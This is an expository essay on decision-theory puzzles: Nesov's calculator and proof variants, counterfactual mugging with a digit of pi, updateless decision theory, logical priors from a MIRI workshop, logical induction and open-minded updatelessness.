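In Nesov's extension of the puzzle, you work out the parity of Q by a method that is wrong once in a trillion times, and you get Even. Omega asks about the branch where you relied on a calculator that is wrong one time in ten, and it showed "odd". The posterior alone favors commanding "even" by about a trillion to one, and the weighted posterior still favors it by more than a hundred billion to one. The prior calculation gives 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for "even" and 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for "odd". As with the two calculators in the drawer, this calculation doesn't include the error rate of your own method, so a better proof wouldn't change the result.

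Over a long series of tests, the prior calculation is right about the sheets. Suppose half of 1,000 formulas are Even. The bad calculator shows "odd" for 50 of the Even formulas and 450 of the Odd ones. If you are disposed to command "even" whenever your method gives Even, Omega will write the wrong answer on 450 of those 500 sheets.

But with an Odd formula, your method would almost never give Even. To fill in those 450 sheets, Omega has to work out what you would command after making a one-in-a-trillion mistake. You could take such tests all your life, command "even" every time Omega asked, and never be wrong about Q, and all the harm would come from what you would have commanded after errors you never made.

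Another commenter, Perplexed, introduced a theorem prover that shows no answer. Suppose you have this in the other branch. A blank screen is as likely if Q is Odd as if it is Even, so the prior calculation gives a tie, however good the proof in your own branch is. This seems strange at first, since a proof ought to outweigh no evidence.

The tie comes from the rule for what Omega writes. Omega fills in the sheet beside the blank screen with what you would command after getting Even, whatever the parity of Q. If it instead used your command after whichever answer your method would really give for that formula, you could command "even" after Even and "odd" after Odd, and the sheet would be right whenever your method was. Your proof would then carry over, but so would a reading from an ordinary calculator, with 99% success. The change therefore gives proof no special status.

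McAllister asked why Nesov couldn't have made the same point with a coin and two scanners of different quality. Nesov answered that he wanted to show that even proven knowledge presumably doesn't help, and that he hoped to describe possible worlds in terms of logical statements. McAllister preferred to do the reverse and treat the parity of Q as a physical fact about what certain mechanisms would do.

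### Is a proof a kind of reading?

McAllister doubted that any separate logical knowledge existed. Suppose the test asks whether 2 + 2 is even. You might picture two pairs of dots and match them up, or go through a proof and check that each line follows from the last. Either way, you rely on your brain, which is an imperfect calculator. McAllister thought that if another version of you got a different answer from his brain, you should still want that version's sheet to match the answer he got. He asked what logical knowledge would be left once you set aside everything that depends on the brain in this way.

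Nesov partly agreed, but replied that you still have to use some particular way of reasoning to think about how your methods might go wrong, and that logic belongs at the level where you simply carry the reasoning out. If you multiply 0.5 by 0.9 and get 0.45, you could doubt the result and check it on a calculator. But deciding how far to trust the calculator would take another calculation, and at some point you have to do one without first estimating its reliability.

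McAllister had described something similar in updateless decision theory (UDT). A UDT agent can be uncertain whether Q is Even, but it doesn't assign a probability to having correctly computed which policy has the highest expected utility. It just computes the expected utilities and acts on the result. An outside observer may wonder whether the agent is working properly.

Nesov's reply shows that you can't treat all your reasoning as a set of readings at once. You can still treat any particular theorem as a reading, because you can always use other reasoning to ask how reliable its proof was. If you found your proof about Q in your branch and might have missed it or got it wrong in another, it plays the same part in the puzzle as a display. If the proof belongs to the reasoning you use to compare policies, then Q is Even in every case you compare, and you command "even". Nesov said he didn't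 know how to fit the two levels together smoothly.

A related problem is whether an agent can trust its later self. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study when a property of an agent "tiles", meaning that the agent keeps it over time. Earlier work concerned agents that had to prove that their actions would meet some standard. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that includes arithmetic can prove "if this system proves X, then X is true" only when it can already prove X. Such an agent therefore can't establish in general that whatever its later self proves will be true. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that this obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and they sketch basic tiling results for several versions of UDT. This gives McAllister some support, since relying on your own future reasoning may be easier if you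 treat its conclusions as very good evidence than if you demand a guarantee.

### One Q or two

The commenter lukstafi asked how to draw the puzzle as a causal diagram. In the diagrams that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed, each fact is a node, and arrows run from causes to effects. You can draw one node for the parity of Q, with an arrow to the display in each branch, or a separate node for Q in each branch.

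You also have to decide how to represent the other branch's "odd" in the diagram. You can treat it as a reading, which is evidence about whatever caused it. Or you can follow Pearl's rule for counterfactuals, where you set the display to "odd" by hand and erase the arrow leading into it, so that it is no longer evidence about Q. With even prior odds and two calculators that are each right 99% of the time, the choices give these results.

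| | "Odd" treated as a reading | "Odd" set by hand |
|---|---|---|
| One node for Q | tie | "even", 99 to 1 |
| A separate node in each branch | "odd", 99 to 1 | tie |

The diagram with one node matches what Nesov stipulated, since the formula is the same in both branches, but neither way of using it gives the command he thought correct. Separate nodes for the two branches do give that command if you treat "odd" as a reading, because you then can't infer anything about Q in the other branch from your own display. But they wrongly allow Q to be Even in one branch and Odd in the other.

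You can get the same answer from a single node if you leave out your own reading and treat only the other display as evidence. The prior calculation does this. The only cases it compares are Q being Even in both branches and Q being Odd in both.

Nesov thought Pearl's diagrams were little help here. In his view, calling two facts independent should mean that you can't infer one from the other, and two nodes for the same formula can't pass that test. He added that even this idea of independence was shaky in a puzzle where the nature of logical knowledge is in question.

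As MC_Escherichia objected, one of these two cases is impossible, but you can't leave it out until you know which one. If you leave out Odd because your display showed "even", you have used the reading, and the sum is no longer the prior calculation.

### Mugging with a digit of pi

Two years before the calculator puzzle, Nesov's (2009) *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* replaced the coin in his mugging with a digit of pi. Omega says it has just found that the 10,000th decimal digit is 8 and, because 8 is even, asks you for $100. Had the digit been odd, Omega would have given you the usual $10,000 if you were someone who pays when it is even. Nesov meant the example to undermine the intuition that a coin could have landed differently but a logical truth couldn't have been different.

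It seems easy to cheat by adopting a policy of working out the digit and paying only if it is odd. When the digit is even, Omega asks for money and you refuse. When it is odd, Omega predicts whether you would pay. If it does this by running an exact copy of you, the copy works out that the digit is odd and pays, so you collect $10,000 even though you would refuse whenever Omega actually asked for money.

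Nesov's Omega instead considers what you would do if the digit were even. The 10,001st digit is 5, so Omega has to alter you to find out. Suppose you are a program containing the line "if this digit of pi is odd, give $100". Omega replaces the test with the answer "no" and runs the rest. The altered program doesn't pay, so you don't get the $10,000. Nesov argued that you do the same thing with an ordinary coin when you replace "heads" with "tails" in the program. But the coin is a single input and easy to find, while the parity of a digit might appear in the program in a disguised form.

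A reader asked whether you should also pay if Omega used the number 0 instead of a digit of pi, and how anyone could work out what would happen if 0 were odd. Nesov replied that a distant digit is fairly easy to isolate because little else that you know depends on it. The parity of a small number is connected to so much else that it would be hard to isolate, but he trusted that the idea extends that far. The reader concluded that there was no objective answer to what you would do if 1 were even, so Omega's verdict would depend on the details of its program.

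The reader allowed an exception for the case where Omega works out what you would do if you were *told* that the digit was even, since Omega then only has to run you with that input. The calculator puzzle falls under this exception because a faulty calculator can show "even" when Q is Odd. The proof variant also does, though only just, because once in a trillion times you would get Even for an Odd formula. Only a perfect method would force Omega to alter your arithmetic. So a proof does no better than a display as long as the question is clear. It might do better if the method were perfect, but then it would no longer be clear what Omega is asking.

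Commenters on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* (2012) tried to make the surgery more precise by comparing proof lengths. If the digit is odd, then "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses" are both provable, since anything follows from a falsehood. But one of them may have a much shorter proof that works through the agent's program without computing the digit, and on this proposal Omega should go by that one.

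This works only when the digit's parity is harder to settle than simple facts about the agent. If the parity has a very short proof, so do both statements. One participant suggested that perhaps you shouldn't pay in that case anyway, since nobody would have agreed beforehand to a gamble on whether 1 equals 1.

Dai suggested treating the pi version as uncertainty about your own program. When your routine for checking digits returns "odd", either the digit is odd or you are a simulation that Omega has altered. You can't tell which, so you should act as though you didn't know the parity. This is an anthropic correction like the one for Omega's copies, except that the reading comes from your own arithmetic instead of the display. It lets you pay while still believing that a logical truth couldn't have been otherwise. Nesov by then preferred to describe the uncertainty as being about what your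 program will do, since you can know the whole program and still not know that until it has run.

### What the prior should already know

With pi, there is no time before a toss to return to, so someone who chooses by the prior has to return to some state of mathematical ignorance.

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too* gives an argument that they should be. An AI has to write a program, P, that will face the mugging with the millionth digit of pi. The AI can't compute the digit, but P will be able to, and the AI keeps P's winnings. Having P pay amounts to a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. The AI considers the two equally likely, so it takes the bet and writes a P that pays. P later proves that the digit is even and pays anyway, although to P this looks like paying because 2 + 2 = 4.

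P can do this only if it keeps a prior that leaves the digit open, and it is hard to say how much other mathematics that prior should leave open. If the prior settles too little, P can't reason. P can't even tell which command is better if it is unsure whether 0.45 is more than 0.05. If the prior includes all the consequences of arithmetic, as standard probability theory requires, it already assigns probability 1 to the digit being even, so P has nothing to gamble on and refuses. With the calculator, the same prior would lead you to command "even" if Q is Even.

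One commenter on the 2012 post explained why mathematics causes trouble that coins don't. UDT works with a fixed collection of possible worlds. Seeing that a box is empty tells you where you might be in the collection, but the agent reasons about the collection without relying on what it sees. A mathematical discovery changes your view of the collection itself, because it tells you what every working calculator in every world will show. Your estimate of how well each policy does can then change while you are following one. The commenter didn't know how to balance the earlier estimate against the later one, and leaned towards not paying.

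In 2013, a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that worked on decision theory, tried to construct a prior of the kind P needs. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* asks for an agent that pays in the mugging with a digit of pi but computes the digit when offered an ordinary bet. These two cases are much like your two tasks in the calculator puzzle. Your own sheet corresponds to the ordinary bet, for which you should use everything you have found out, and Omega's sheet corresponds to the mugging.

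The group first tried adding axioms to a theory at random, rejecting any that led to a contradiction by a short proof. This can get stuck, because sometimes an axiom and its denial are both rejected. Next they scored theories by how many consistency tests they passed, and said that A counterfactually implies B if the best-scoring theory with A also contains B. Under this definition, the ordinary axioms of arithmetic counterfactually imply both that arithmetic is consistent and that it isn't, since either statement can be added to them without contradiction.

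The attempt they kept uses a weighted set of theories, some of which may be inconsistent. One might be arithmetic plus "the billionth digit of pi is even", and another arithmetic plus "the billionth digit of pi is odd". One of these contains a contradiction, but finding it takes a long computation. To predict what an act would lead to, the agent samples valid proofs from these theories, with probability depending on their length, and looks at the ones that begin with the act and end with a utility. Short proofs rarely expose the contradiction, so the agent can reason sensibly about both cases.

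At first this agent would also have taken the ordinary bet without computing the digit, because it cared equally about both theories. The fix was to have it choose which program to run next instead of which answer to give. It can then choose "compute the digit, then bet accordingly", which does better than betting without computing it. The *Notes* call the result UDT1.5 and report that, given a suitable prior, it handles both problems. The agent still needs weights for the theories, and the proposal is that it inherits them from creators who couldn't do the calculation, which suits a program like P better than a person taking a test.

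It also isn't clear how ignorant you should pretend to be. In *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*, Dai (2012) imagines people who want to build an AI together and must agree how much weight to give each person's goals. If they fix the weights now, the weights will probably look wrong once the AI knows more mathematics. If they leave the decision to the AI, someone may lose out because of a fact nobody could have worked out in time. Dai asks whether they should go further and bargain as if they knew even less than they do.

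### Learning some things and not others

Logical induction is a more systematic way to handle uncertainty about mathematics. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) introduces the subject with the example of the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi. A logical inductor sets its credences like prices in a market where simple programs trade on mathematical statements. It chooses the prices so that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The prices improve as it runs and finds more proofs. Until it has computed a distant digit of pi, it gives about even odds that the digit is even.

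A logical inductor therefore supplies a possible prior for each stage of its running, but it doesn't determine at which stage you should stop and fix your policy. Martín Soto and Abram Demski tried to build updateless agents out of logical inductors, work that came up in the discussion of Dai's *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*. Soto (2024) reports in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that the framework only made the difficulty look more fundamental, because what to update on remained a free choice.

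Soto describes a trade-off in learning a digit of pi. Knowing the digit lets you answer questions about it and do better mathematics, but if you let it guide all your decisions, you lose the benefits of coordinating with the self who would have found the other parity. You can't avoid this by learning everything first and then deciding which parts to use, because that decision will depend on what you have learned. If you knew the digit would only be useful for answering a quiz question, you could plan to compute it for the quiz and then forget it, but you usually don't know in advance where knowledge will be useful.

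Soto concedes that updatelessness is what you need if you have a prior and simply want to maximize expected value by it. He still suspects that updateless agents would do worse on average in complicated environments, partly because they would be stuck with mistaken priors. This is a weak objection to "odd" in the calculator puzzle, where Nesov stipulated everything relevant and you have no reason to think the prior is a bad one, but it is a stronger one if the policy has to last a lifetime.

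*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) gives an example of being stuck. Omega asks for your money, you pay, and a week later it makes the same request about the same coin toss. Your prior still gives heads and tails equal weight, so you pay again. At $100 a week, you would be $5,200 poorer after a year, even though you have no doubt about how the coin landed. Someone who was willing to pay once may begin to wonder whether to keep acting on the original prior.

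Open-minded updatelessness is an attempt to relax UDT's commitment to its prior without abandoning it. *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a description that Demski edited in May 2026, says that UDT in some senses doesn't learn, and that the new approach allows some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence. One of the people who first formulated the approach commented on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* that the idea was to revise your prior when you become aware of new possibilities or reflect on the principles for choosing a prior.

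A proof that Q is Even does neither of these things. You already knew that Q might be Even, and the proof only rules out the alternative, which a reading also does, though less completely. So on this account, you would still command "odd" after proving that Q is Even. You would command "even" only if you had a reason to think your prior should have included the proof all along. That is easy to believe if Q is 2 + 2, but much harder if Q took you a week to work out.
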